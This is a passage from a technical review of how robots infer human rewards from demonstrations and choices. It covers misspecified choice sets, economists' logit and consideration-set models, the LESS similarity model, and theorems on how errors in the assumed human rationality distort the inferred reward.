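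For each grid, the researchers collected every trajectory that was optimal under at least one candidate reward, then drew C_H and C_R at random from that collection. They drew six pairs of sets per class in each grid, for 24 cases per class. In every case, a simulated person demonstrated the best trajectory in C_H. They then calculated what a robot would infer using C_H and using C_R, and had it plan for the average reward function under each belief.

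They compared the two robots on two measures. *Entropy change* is the entropy (uncertainty) of the belief formed with C_H minus that of the belief formed with C_R, so a positive change means that the wrong set made the robot overconfident. *Performance loss* is the true return earned by the robot that used C_H minus that earned by the robot that used C_R. It can be negative, because a wrong set sometimes leads to better behaviour than the correct one.

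| Class | Effect on confidence | Mean performance loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too high (mean entropy change 0.26) | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | Too low (mean entropy change −0.26) | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | Too high in the median case | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | Too low in the median case | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| B3 | No clear direction | 2.06 | 6.38 |

The median loss was zero in every class. The wrong set usually did not shift the robot's belief enough to make its behaviour worse, and a minority of cases determined the averages. This is especially true of B3, where the largest loss was 24.7, compared with 1.6 in B2 and 1.2 in A3. That case accounts for half of the total loss in B3, and without it the mean would be about 1.07. With 24 cases and so much spread, the standard error of the B3 mean is about 1.3. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that B3 errors can be disastrous,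 but only a rough estimate of the average loss they cause.

One of the paper's examples shows how B3 misleads the robot. The person has two poor trajectories to choose from and picks the one that crosses slightly less lava. When C_R contains both of them plus some others (B2), the robot correctly infers that lava is bad. But some of the added trajectories are shorter and cross just as much lava, so the robot wrongly infers that the person likes long routes. In the B3 version, the demonstration is the longest trajectory in C_R and crosses the most lava, so the robot concludes that the person wants both length and lava, when they want neither.

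The simulated person never made a mistake, but the robot assumed noisy choices that follow the Boltzmann rule. Even the robot with the correct set of options therefore had a wrong feedback model, and the reported losses compare two misspecified robots. A wrong set might add to the error in β or partly offset it, and the experiment cannot separate these effects. The assumed noise can also hide an error in the robot's set of options. In the B2 case worked by hand, a robot that assumed the person never made mistakes would have noticed a contradiction, because the option worth 0 is not the best of the three under either hypothesis.

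Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random sets are not very realistic, so they also tried a more natural bias in a fifth grid. Their simulated person considers only trajectories that end at the goal, since "goal" suggests an ending. The robot treats the goal as just one of several reward features, and C_R includes a trajectory that avoids the lava altogether but does not end at the goal. The person gives a long demonstration that crosses lava on its way to the goal. The robot assumes that they considered the lava-free trajectory and rejected it, so its belief about the reward ends up badly wrong, with a performance loss of 0.666 and an entropy change of −0.614. Although this is a single constructed case, one extra trajectory in C_R was enough to cause the error.

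### A theorem about errors that cancel

The results for A1 and A2 mirror each other exactly, which would be very unlikely if the researchers had drawn the two samples independently. They presumably made the A2 pairs by swapping the sets in the A1 pairs, in which case the two rows of the table are a single set of results. The paper's theorem is based on the same swap.

The theorem has two main premises. First, the person would choose the same option from either set. Second, the pair of sets comes from a random process in which, for any sets X and Y, C_H = X with C_R = Y is as likely as C_H = Y with C_R = X. Under these conditions, the expected performance loss is zero.

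For the proof, let R(X, c) be the true return earned by a robot that assumes the set X, observes the choice c and acts on what it infers. If the person has X and the robot assumes Y, then

loss(X, Y) = R(X, c) − R(Y, c)

By the first premise, exchanging the sets does not change c, so

loss(Y, X) = R(Y, c) − R(X, c) = −loss(X, Y)

By the second premise, the two situations are equally likely, so every loss cancels against an equal gain. The expected change in entropy is zero for the same reason.

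Both premises hold for A1 and A2 together if the person never slips. They do not hold for either class alone, because swapping the sets in an A1 case produces an A2 case. They also hold for A3 if the sampling is symmetric, because swapping the sets there produces another A3 case. This fits the mean loss of −0.001. It also suggests that the apparent overconfidence in A3 may be due to chance, because a symmetric process would make overconfidence and underconfidence equally common.

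The first premise fails in B2 and B3. A person who had the robot's set would have chosen the best option in it, but that option was not available to the real person. Exchanging the sets therefore produces the easy case, where the person does something the robot considers impossible. The harmful B cases have no helpful counterparts to cancel them.

The second premise is hard to satisfy outside a simulation. A designer would have to leave out real options as often as they add imaginary ones, with the two kinds of error balancing exactly. A designer who always assumes that people can demonstrate anything errs in only one direction, so the theorem doesn't apply.

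The proof also doesn't use Bayes' rule or the Boltzmann rule, so the theorem would hold even for a robot that drew absurd conclusions from C_R and c, as long as it did so consistently. The theorem is about an average over pairs of sets and does not show that reward inference is robust to a wrong choice set. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Freedman and colleagues found no losses at all in some cases, which readers could easily mistake for a guarantee of safety. In A3, losses and gains ranged from about −1.1 to 1.2, with a mean of almost zero. A person whose robot makes the same harmful mistake every day doesn't benefit from the gains that other people's robots make. And because loss is measured against a robot that knows C_H, it can be zero even when both robots behave poorly.

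### Should a robot assume too many options or too few?

Freedman and colleagues tentatively advise designers to make C_R large. A larger set makes A2, where misspecification helped on average, more likely and B3 less likely. If C_R contains every physically possible trajectory, it must contain C_H, so B3 cannot occur.

The benefit in A2 is weak support for this. The mean gain was 0.04 with a standard error of about 0.10, so the data are compatible with no benefit or a small harm. The quartiles printed for A1 and A2 do not help settle this, because in both cases the first is larger than the third. Avoiding B3 is a better reason, given the size of its worst losses, but B2 can still occur. The set was too large in the goal-bias experiment and in the second row of the table worked by hand, where belief in the truth fell to 0.31.

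Freedman and colleagues note that in B2, the person's choice cannot be the worst element of C_R if C_H has more than one option, because C_R also contains the worse options that the person turned down. If the person had only one option, it can be the worst in C_R. A shopper who would have preferred the plain peanuts but never saw them appears to have made the worst possible choice, even though the robot's only mistake was to assume that the plain peanuts were among the shopper's options.

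Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, give the opposite advice. They imagine someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright but, at best, spills three quarters of the coffee. If the robot assumes the person could have demonstrated anything from a full cup to an empty one, it concludes that they wanted to spill the coffee, since most of the alternatives spill less. If it compares the demonstration only with clumsier demonstrations, it learns that the person wanted to keep the cup upright.

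Their theoretical argument assumes a person who always picks the best option they have, and a robot that knows this. If C_R lies inside C_H and includes the person's choice, that choice is also the best in C_R, so the robot never rules out the true reward. At worst, C_R contains only that choice and the robot learns nothing. If C_R is too large, it may contain something better than the person's choice. The robot then rules out the true reward and may become certain of a wrong one. This favours assuming too few options if the designer worries most about the worst case.

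The two papers also reach different conclusions about confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that a set that is too large makes the robot overconfident, because each added option can only rule out more rewards. Freedman and colleagues found that such sets usually made it underconfident. The noise their robot assumed may explain the difference. Suppose a person picks a route worth 1 under the true reward and 0 under a rival reward, over a route with those values swapped. With β = 1, the robot's belief in the true reward is 0.73. If the robot adds a near copy of the chosen route to C_R, the true reward predicts the choice less strongly, because the person might equally have picked the copy, and the belief drops to 0.67. For a faultless person who slightly prefers the original, the copy would make no difference. Still, Jonnavittula and Losey also found overconfidence in simulations with noisy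 people, so neither direction holds in general.

We can compare the two pieces of advice using the figures from Freedman and colleagues. A set that is too small always falls in A1, with a mean loss of 0.04. A set that is too large has a mean loss of −0.04 if the person had the best option and 0.23 if they did not. The small set is therefore better if the best option is out of reach in more than about 30% of cases. The averages are too noisy to take that threshold literally, but they show that the better choice depends on how often people can demonstrate what they want. People controlling robots remotely often cannot do so. In three tasks studied in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026), unaided operators succeeded at most once in ten attempts.

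A small set is safe only if the person really had every option in it. A robot that guesses carelessly may include one excellent trajectory the person could not produce and leave out the poor ones they could, which puts it in B3. The advice to assume too few options is therefore harder to follow than the advice to assume too many, which requires no knowledge of the person.

Jonnavittula and Losey try to meet this condition by constructing C_R from the demonstrations. They add versions of each demonstration with small random deviations, fewer joystick commands, or commands that change less. A person who managed the original could probably have produced these too. Waiting for people to reveal their other options would take too long, because people who are trying to teach avoid giving bad demonstrations. In one example, a person has two options whose rewards differ by 1, and β = 5. The chance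 of seeing the worse option in 50 demonstrations is then at most 29%.

### Tests with people and other kinds of feedback

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have tested the five classes with real people or with any feedback other than demonstrations. Freedman and colleagues planned to try other kinds of feedback and to base the person's choice set on real human biases. The theorem would still hold for other kinds of feedback because it uses nothing specific to demonstrations, and the arithmetic of the reversal would hold too. The measured losses may not generalize, since they come from lava grids.

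Jonnavittula and Losey ran the closest test with people. Ten students controlled a robot arm with a joystick and gave three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks. In one task, they had to put rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle but could not rotate the arm. In another, they had to stack a marker while the system added noise to the arm's movements. In the third, moving a cup of coffee across the table also tilted it. When the robot assumed that the students could have demonstrated anything, it learned to reproduce their flawed demonstrations. The robot that used the constructed sets estimated the intended reward more accurately and had a lower performance loss, and the students preferred it. Adding only the randomly perturbed versions worked less well.

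This is good evidence that assuming too many options does harm when people cannot show what they want. But in all three tasks, the experimenters made it impossible for people to demonstrate the ideal behaviour. They did not measure the harm from assuming a small set when people can demonstrate it, which is where Freedman and colleagues expected a large set to help.

Another approach makes the learned reward depend less on what the person was able to do. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, assume that a demonstrator reaches the right goal but may get there inefficiently. Their method infers a reward for progress towards the goal and ignores which actions the person used. In a simple grid where demonstrators could not move diagonally, only the robot trained this way found the diagonal shortcut. They also tested a real arm, using demonstrations given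 with a joystick that controlled one axis at a time. A robot that copied the demonstrations took 100 seconds to pick up an object, while one trained with their method took 12. The methods compared differ in several other respects, so these results do not isolate the effect of the choice set. The approach also needs a task with a clear goal state, and it would discard useful information if the person had chosen a slow route on purpose.

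Even in a comparison, where the robot knows which two options it showed, a person can overlook something about one of them. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analyses people who notice some differences more readily than others. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but B's advantage over C is obvious while A's advantage over C is hard to spot. In every pairing, most people choose correctly, but B beats C by a much wider margin than A does. A standard reward model treats a larger majority as evidence of a larger difference in reward, so it can rank B above A. Here the choice set is correct, and the error comes from assuming that people examine every pair equally well.

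## Estimating which options a person considered

Economists face the robot's problem on a larger scale. They can see what a household bought, and often what the shop stocked, but not what the household noticed. They also use the Boltzmann rule, which they call the logit model. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the standard economic model of repeated decisions gives the same choice probabilities as the version of the rule now common in reward inference. The two fields interpret the randomness differently. Economists assume that people always pick what they like best at that moment, but that the researcher cannot see part of what they like.

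### When a sample of the options is enough

Under the Boltzmann rule, the odds between two options depend only on those two, because they share a denominator and it cancels:

P(a) / P(b) = exp(β · (score(a) − score(b)))

This property is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Adding a third option can lower the probabilities of a and b, but it lowers both by the same factor.

*Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (McFadden, 1978) uses this property to study where people live. A city has too many homes for a researcher to list, but the paper shows that the researcher can instead compare each household's home with a small random sample of the others it could have chosen. If the choices follow the logit model, the estimated preferences still approach the true ones as the number of households grows.

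For example, suppose three packets of peanuts contain zero, one and two extra handfuls. A shopper who values each handful at 1, with β = 1, buys the packets with probabilities 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If a researcher leaves out the largest packet and discards every purchase of it, the other two still sell in a ratio of 1 to e. The estimated value of a handful therefore approaches 1, though more slowly because fewer purchases remain.

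The way the researcher draws the sample also matters. McFadden's simplest condition is that the researcher would have been equally likely to draw the same sample whichever of its members the person had chosen. Adding a random alternative to the chosen option meets this condition. If the probabilities differ but none is zero, the researcher can correct for this by adding to each option's score the logarithm of the probability of drawing the sample if the person had chosen that option.

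Adding options that the person never considered can reverse the inferred preference. If the shopper wants more peanuts but never notices the largest packet, they buy the smallest with probability 0.27 and the middle one with probability 0.73. A researcher who assumes that the shopper considered all three treats the largest packet as one they rejected. With unlimited data, the best-fitting value of a handful is about −0.4, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the shopper wants fewer peanuts.

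McFadden's result describes where an estimate settles after many noisy choices, so it does not conflict with the simulations by Freedman and colleagues, in which robots that assumed too few options tended to be overconfident. In those simulations, the robot saw a single choice by a person who never made mistakes. Errors cannot average out over one choice, and faultless choices do not follow the logit model.

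After a single choice, assuming a smaller set of options can make a robot more or less confident, depending on which option is missing. Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to a handful of peanuts being worth 1 or −1, and then sees the shopper buy the largest packet. If it assumes all three packets were options, the probability it assigns to 1 rises to 0.88. If it leaves out the packet with no extra peanuts, that probability rises only to 0.73. Leaving out a near copy of the chosen option would instead make the robot more confident, so small sets do not always produce the overconfidence seen in the simulations.

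### Separating attention from preference

A two-stage model treats noticing and choosing as separate steps. The economist Charles Manski set out the general form in 1977:

P(i) = Σ P(C) · P(i | C)

The sum runs over every set C that contains option i. P(C) is the probability that the person considers exactly that set, and P(i | C) is the probability that they then choose i from it, usually given by the logit rule.

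Different combinations of the two steps can produce the same purchases. A shopper who never buys the largest packet may not have noticed it or may dislike it. If the shelf never changes, we cannot tell which, however many purchases we observe.

*What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) estimates which options people considered from how their choices respond to changes in the options' characteristics, such as price. If people consider every option, a small increase in A's price raises B's share of purchases by as much as an equal increase in B's price raises A's share. This symmetry breaks down if a price change also affects which options people consider.

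Insurance with a default plan is a simple case. Suppose people renew the default without looking at anything else unless something prompts them to compare all the plans. Let μ be the probability that they compare. A rise in the default's price makes it less attractive to people who are already comparing, and also prompts more people to compare. A rise in plan B's price has only the first kind of effect. The difference between the two therefore isolates attention:

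proportional change in μ = (effect of default's price on B's share − effect of B's price on default's share) / B's share

If B has a share of 0.2 and the two effects of a one-pound rise are 0.010 and 0.004, each extra pound on the default's price makes people 3% more likely to compare plans.

This calculation assumes that prices change for reasons unrelated to people's tastes and that a one-pound price increase matters equally to them for every plan. It also assumes that only the default's price prompts people to compare plans, and that those who compare consider every plan. Even if all this holds, the calculation gives only changes in μ. Finding the level of μ requires another assumption, such as that everyone compares plans once the default is expensive enough.

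In a working paper with the same title, Abaluck and Adams (2017) recovered both preferences and consideration probabilities from people's final choices alone in a laboratory experiment. They also applied the model to hotel bookings on Expedia and to Medicare drug insurance.

*A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2021) describes two broad approaches. The first averages over the possible sets, as in Manski's formula, and requires a model of how people come to consider each set. The second compares only options that must have been in the true set, such as a shopper's other purchases, which the shopper evidently considered. Crawford and colleagues call a combination of observed choices that lies within the true set a *sufficient set*. The second approach needs no model of attention, but it relies on independence of irrelevant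 alternatives and on the shopper still considering what they bought at other times. It also gives no information about the preferences of someone who always buys the same thing.

Even a set that contains only options the person really considered can lead to wrong estimates of their preferences. Suppose a shopper chooses A over B with odds of three to one each week, and a researcher compares each purchase with all the shopper's purchases so far, including the current one. In the second week, the shopper switches from A to B with probability 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, and from B to A with the same probability. If the shopper buys the same product again, the set contains only that product, so the researcher learns nothing from the purchase. The researcher therefore learns only from the switches, which are equally likely in both directions, and concludes that the shopper likes A and B equally.

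The error comes from breaking McFadden's condition on how the sample is drawn. When the shopper switches from A to B, the set contains both products, but it would have contained only A if the shopper had bought A again. A researcher who instead builds the set only from earlier weeks, and skips weeks when the shopper buys something new, gets odds of three to one.

Guevara points out in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation"* that the survey used McFadden's result imprecisely. In a published correction, Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022) state that their estimator was wrong as first defined and that a sufficient set must treat its members symmetrically.

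Researchers can also assume less and accept a range of answers. For example, if everyone considers at least two options, nobody picks the option they like least among those on offer. Restrictions like this rule out some preferences without identifying a single one. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2021) applies this approach to households' choices of car insurance deductibles. It finds that more than three in four households must have considered a limited set of deductibles for the model to explain their choices. That figure still depends on the model of preferences, which assumes that households maximise expected utility.

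### Ten ways to go left

Independence of irrelevant alternatives makes sampling possible, but it describes choices among similar options poorly. Suppose a person can go left or right around an obstacle, and the two routes are equally good. The Boltzmann rule gives each a probability of 0.5. If we add nine near-copies of the left route, each a few millimetres from the original, the rule gives each of the eleven routes a probability of 1/11. The probability of going left rises to 10/11, or 0.91, even though the person's reasons for going left or right have not changed.

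McFadden's paper addresses this problem too, with a model that groups similar options. A parameter σ measures how alike the members of a group are. For ten equally good left routes and one right route, the model gives

P(right) = 1 / (1 + 10^(1 − σ))

When σ = 0, this is the Boltzmann rule, and the person goes left with probability 0.91. The probability falls to 0.76 when σ = 0.5 and approaches 0.5 as σ approaches 1, where the ten routes count as one. The simple sampling result does not hold in such cases. Guevara and Ben-Akiva note that it requires the true model to be logit, and that similar options, such as neighbouring homes, can easily violate this assumption.

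For robots, near-copies are the normal case, since a trajectory can usually be shifted slightly to make another. Sorting them into groups is awkward because there are no clear boundaries. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, instead divide each trajectory's weight by its total similarity to all the available trajectories:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(r(ξ)) / Σ similarity(ξ, ξ′)

Here r(ξ) is the trajectory's reward, and the sum includes ξ itself. The similarity of two trajectories falls as the distance between their features grows. If the ten left routes are nearly identical, each has a total similarity of 10 and the right route has 1. Together the left routes carry the same weight as the right one, and the probability of going left returns to 0.5.

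An online study compared this model, called LESS, with the Boltzmann rule. One group saw a left route and a right route of equal length, and a bad route through an obstacle that served as an attention check. They chose left 47.5% of the time. Another group saw the same routes plus two more on the right, similar to the original right route. The Boltzmann rule predicted that this group would choose left 23% of the time, and LESS predicted no change from 47.5%. The group chose left 41% of the time.

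That is much closer to the LESS prediction, and the difference from the Boltzmann prediction was statistically significant. However, the second group had only 37 people, so the standard error is about 8 percentage points. The result fits both LESS and a model in which similar options together count as somewhat more than one option. Taken literally, 41% means that the three right-hand routes together counted as about 1.3 options.

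Near-copies also distort what a robot learns under the Boltzmann rule. It learns too little from a demonstration with many similar alternatives, as in the earlier example of the copied route, and too much from one with few. Bobu and colleagues simulated demonstrations from the Boltzmann model and from LESS, then used each model to infer the reward from them. Inference was better when the robot's model matched the one that generated the demonstrations. The case for LESS therefore depends on how people behave, and the main evidence on that is the online study.

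The researchers also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. The denominator covers too many trajectories to compute exactly, so the robot used random samples of them. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent conclusions from a single demonstration than the Boltzmann rule did with samples of 10 to 100 trajectories, but there was no clear difference with 300 or 1,000. When the researchers combined all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann rule was more consistent. The people's true rewards were unknown, so the experiment measured consistency, not accuracy.

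LESS makes the robot's inference depend less on how many versions of each route the robot happens to list, but it cannot determine whether the person noticed the left side at all.

### Inferring the options along with the reward

A robot could in principle treat the choice set as another unknown and apply Manski's formula, but there are too many possible sets for this to be practical. Ten options have 1,023 non-empty subsets, and twenty have more than a million. The board of nine squares allows about a million sequences of ten actions, and the number of subsets of those sequences has more than 300,000 digits. Any workable method has to assume that most sets are impossible or that the sets follow a simple pattern.

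In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cundy and Filan (2018) assume that people choose among familiar methods. Someone crossing a city may decide between walking and taking a taxi without thinking of borrowing a friend's bicycle, even if that would be fastest. If they take the taxi, a robot that assumes they considered the bicycle might infer that they enjoy taxi rides.

In this model, the person uses the Boltzmann rule to choose among single actions and methods that can take many steps. The robot observes only the steps. A drive past someone's workplace might be one use of the method "go to work" or a series of separate turns, so the robot adds up the probabilities of all the explanations that fit.

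Cundy and Filan tested the model on Wikispeedia, a game in which players follow links from one Wikipedia article to a target article. It predicted players' targets considerably better than standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. It still had an advantage when the robot had only vague information about the available methods and had to infer them along with the preferences. But the number of explanations can grow exponentially with the number of places a method might lead to. Discarding the unlikely ones would save time, but this is safe only if the robot already has a good model of the person.

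Unlike an economist working from old sales records, a robot can ask the person which options they considered. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot could look for feedback that seems implausible given its assumed choice set, and then check that set with the person. They left the design of such a method to future work.

Recent surveys cover this problem only briefly. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) list as a limitation that their model of demonstrations assumes a fully known menu. For a language model, that menu would be every response a person could have written. Rawat and Rust take the available actions in each state as given. They discuss at length why behaviour may not reveal a person's rewards and beliefs, but that discussion does not cover options the researcher cannot observe.

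## When the assumed rationality of the person is wrong

A robot may know which options a person had and what each one stood for, and still misjudge how the person chose. Under the Boltzmann rule, people make mistakes at random, and make them less often when they would lose more reward. But many human mistakes are systematic. For example, people undervalue distant rewards and overestimate their control over chance events.

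### One behaviour, many explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. A robot sees only the behaviour. If it assumes nothing about the planner, every reward function fits, because there is a possible planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour.

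A shopper who buys the flashier of two packets of peanuts might like it and choose well, dislike it and choose as badly as possible, or care about neither packet and act from habit. Watching the same shopper in more shops may not help, because all three accounts can predict every purchase. Whatever policy the robot adopts, some reward function that fits the shopper's behaviour gives the robot a performance loss of at least half the worst possible.

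Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to identify their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward yields the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. Some absurd pairs come close to that minimum, such as a planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero everywhere, or a planner that chooses the largest immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The pair that people would recognise as correct is probably more complex because it has to specify each bias and its strength, though the argument for this is informal. Simplicity also fails to distinguish a pair from its mirror image, in which the person has the opposite tastes and systematically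 works against them.

Choosing between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The Boltzmann rule contains one that is easy to overlook, that β is positive. Reversing the sign of β and of every reward leaves the rule's predictions unchanged, so only this assumption rules out the self-defeating shopper. A weaker assumption is that the planner follows the Boltzmann rule only approximately. People must share assumptions like these, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

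### A person who looks only a few steps ahead

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tests how a wrong assumption about the way a person plans affects reward inference. It simulates people with known biases and gives a robot either the right model of the bias or the Boltzmann rule. One simulated person plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. In a small icy grid, this person heads for a modest reward nearby because the larger one is beyond their planning horizon.

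Some illustrative numbers show what goes wrong. Suppose a reward three steps away is worth 1. Another, six steps away, is worth either 4 or 0, and the robot gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. The true value is 4. The person plans four steps ahead, so they take the near reward either way. A robot that knows this learns nothing from the choice. A robot that applies the Boltzmann rule to the two rewards with β = 1 calculates

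P(near | far is worth 4) = e¹ / (e¹ + e⁴) = 0.05

P(near | far is worth 0) = e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.73

and its belief in the truth falls from 0.5 to 0.06. After five such choices it is about one in a million. The distant reward has the same effect as the packet that the peanut shopper never saw, so an error in the choice rule and an error in the choice set can produce the same mistake.

Chan and colleagues scored the robot by its *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward. In this example, the log loss is 0.69 before the robot sees anything and 2.8 after one choice, so the robot would have done better to ignore the person. In simulations of randomly generated worlds and a driving task, treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational could also leave the robot worse off than if it had relied on its prior.

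If the robot models a person's bias correctly, it can learn more from them than from a rational person. Suppose the icy grid has a large reward worth 4 and a small one worth either 1 or 0. A rational person detours around a hole to reach the large one in both cases, so the robot learns nothing about the small one from their route. A person who plans five steps ahead goes for the small one if it is worth 1. In the driving task, a car had to merge between two others, and the four candidate rewards differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, and the robot's log loss was 1.38, almost exactly what it would be if the robot gave all four equal probability. Drivers who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the log loss fell to 0.69.

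Of the nine kinds of planner tested in the random worlds, eight were either rational or had biases that a robot could exploit at some setting. Only the model of loss aversion never beat rational behaviour.

The comparison used the best setting for each bias, which overstates how much the biases help, and the benefit depends on knowing the bias precisely. Less precise knowledge is enough to avoid the worst errors. A robot that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength usually did better than one that assumed the Boltzmann rule, and so did a robot that mistook a short horizon for heavy discounting. All these people were simulated, because nobody knows a real person's true reward well enough to check the inferred reward against it.

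### How far a small error can spread

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a nearly correct model of the person guarantees a nearly correct reward. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the true to the assumed probability of what the person does. It is zero when the two models agree.

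Their first result is an example in which a tiny error in the model of the person ruins the inference. A person picks a number between 0 and 1. The reward has one unknown parameter, θ. Low numbers are good when θ is near 0, and high numbers are good when it is near 1. The robot assumes the person follows the Boltzmann rule, so when it sees a single choice, the number 1, it infers that θ is near 1. But this person departs from the rule only when θ is almost 0, by overweighting a minute interval around 1 by a factor of a billion. Someone who knew this would infer from the same choice that θ is almost 0. Yet if the interval is a trillionth wide, the person lands in it only about three times in 10,000, so the KL divergence between the model and the person's actual behavior is tiny.

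Hong and colleagues prove that for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of observations, there is a person for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters exceeds half of its largest possible value. They prove this by making the person depart from the assumed model exactly where the data lie, which they consider unlikely in practice.

Their second result rules out such quirks with a condition called strong log-concavity. Plotted against the reward parameters, the log-probability of every action must curve downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least some constant c. Then

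average squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) · KL divergence

With unlimited data, the robot picks the θ with the highest average log-probability. Because of the curvature, the average log-probability at the true θ is below this maximum by at least c/2 times the squared error in the robot's estimate. The maximum is no higher than the average log-probability under the true process that generates the person's behaviour, because no model can predict that behaviour better on average. The KL divergence between the true process and the assumed model at the true θ is the difference between their average log-probabilities, so it is at least c/2 times the squared error.

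The condition can fail in ordinary settings. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when θ is low or high but not when it is in between, so the log-probability of going up falls and then rises as θ increases. The bound can also be weak when the condition holds. Under the logistic rule with β = 1, the curvature c with respect to the gap between two options' scores is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better option. The factor 2/c in the bound is therefore 8 when p = 0.5 and about 200 when p = 0.99.

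Hong and colleagues prove that, for a person with the wrong discount factor, the KL divergence grows at most in proportion to the error. But the constant of proportionality is very large. In a grid with five actions and a top reward of 3, the bound for discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97 is 500, while even a robot that thought the person chose entirely at random would have a KL divergence of at most 1.6.

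Their experiments were more encouraging than the bounds. In grid worlds, simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping or discounted the future too heavily, and small errors in the robot's model of them produced small errors in the inferred reward. The same was true in a spacecraft-landing game, where the robot had to infer the position of the landing pad. Ten real people also played the game, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these flights, then moved the robot's assumed model step by step from a near-optimal pilot towards the imitation. The error in the inferred position fell as the model improved. But in all these experiments the robot had to infer only one number, so a wrong model could distort the result in only a few ways.

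### Which errors a model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow the reward to be any function of a state, an action and the next state. As before, g is the process that turns the true reward R\* into behaviour, and f is the process that the robot assumes. With unlimited data, the robot settles on a reward R′ for which

f(R′) = g(R\*)

They call f robust to g if every such R′ is equivalent to R\*. Equivalence can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that every inferred reward be equivalent to R\* when f is the correct model, and that f be able to produce any behaviour that g produces.

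The Boltzmann rule passes the strict test for any error in β, but for no other error. An error in β only rescales the inferred rewards, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The rule passes the looser test for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, because the robot treats the most frequent actions in each state as the best ones. It fails even this test for the short-sighted person, whose most frequent action is sometimes a poor one.

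A robot that assumes people always act optimally treats the actions it sees as the full set of optimal actions. Any difference between the observed actions and the optimal ones therefore leads it to infer a reward with the wrong optimal policies. For example, right and down are equally good moves from the centre of the nine-square board. If a person always goes right from there, they are acting optimally, but the robot concludes that down is worse.

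None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explain this with three states, and the numbers here are added. A person can go straight to a finish for a reward of 1 or stop on the way. Stopping costs 90 now and pays 100 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, stopping is worth

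−90 + 0.9 · 100 = 0

so the person usually goes straight to the finish. If the robot believes the discount factor is 0.95, it infers that stopping is worth 1 less than going straight. But at 0.95 the true reward makes stopping worth −90 + 95 = 5, so the robot has the preference backwards. Making the error smaller does not remove the problem. If the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.901, a cost of 9,000 followed by a payment of 10,000 has the same effect.

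The person in this example would behave identically if stopping carried no penalty and no reward. *Potential shaping* moves reward between time steps in a way that the discount factor exactly cancels. It has no effect on the person's behaviour, but the changes no longer cancel under a different discount factor.

A similar problem arises when the robot is wrong about how actions affect the world. Suppose a person walks on a slippery floor, where a step to the right sometimes carries them diagonally. A robot that believes the floor is dry infers a reward for moving straight right. Its model has no diagonal moves, so the reward it learns for them can be anything, including a large penalty. The learned reward could then favour going left on the real floor.

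A small error in the discount factor can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate presumed otherwise in 2023, but tested the

 presumption in a later paper and proved that it does not hold in general. The later paper measures the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, for the same ranking of policies, to 1, for the opposite ranking. Two unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. If the discount factor or the dynamics are wrong by any amount, however small, no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5. The paper also proves that no model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward is robust to arbitrary small changes in behaviour. For instance, two people with opposite but very weak preferences both act almost at random, so their behaviour is nearly the same.

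These theorems are compatible with the bound of Hong and colleagues, despite seeming to contradict it, because the two make different assumptions about the possible rewards. Potential shaping changes the reward without changing behaviour, so the log-probability of the behaviour stays constant as shaping is added, and strong log-concavity fails. Hong and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the data determine a unique set of parameters. Skalse and Abate object that this is rarely true, and that numerical distance between parameters is a poor measure of how much rewards differ, since two rewards with very small values can be close together yet rank all policies in opposite orders.

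The negative theorems concern only the worst case, and a single awkward reward function is enough to break a guarantee. A robot that considers only a few plausible rewards may never encounter such a function. For example, if only one transition in the task carries any reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal. Restricting the candidate rewards is therefore a defence against misspecification, provided that the true reward is among them.

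### Why β still matters

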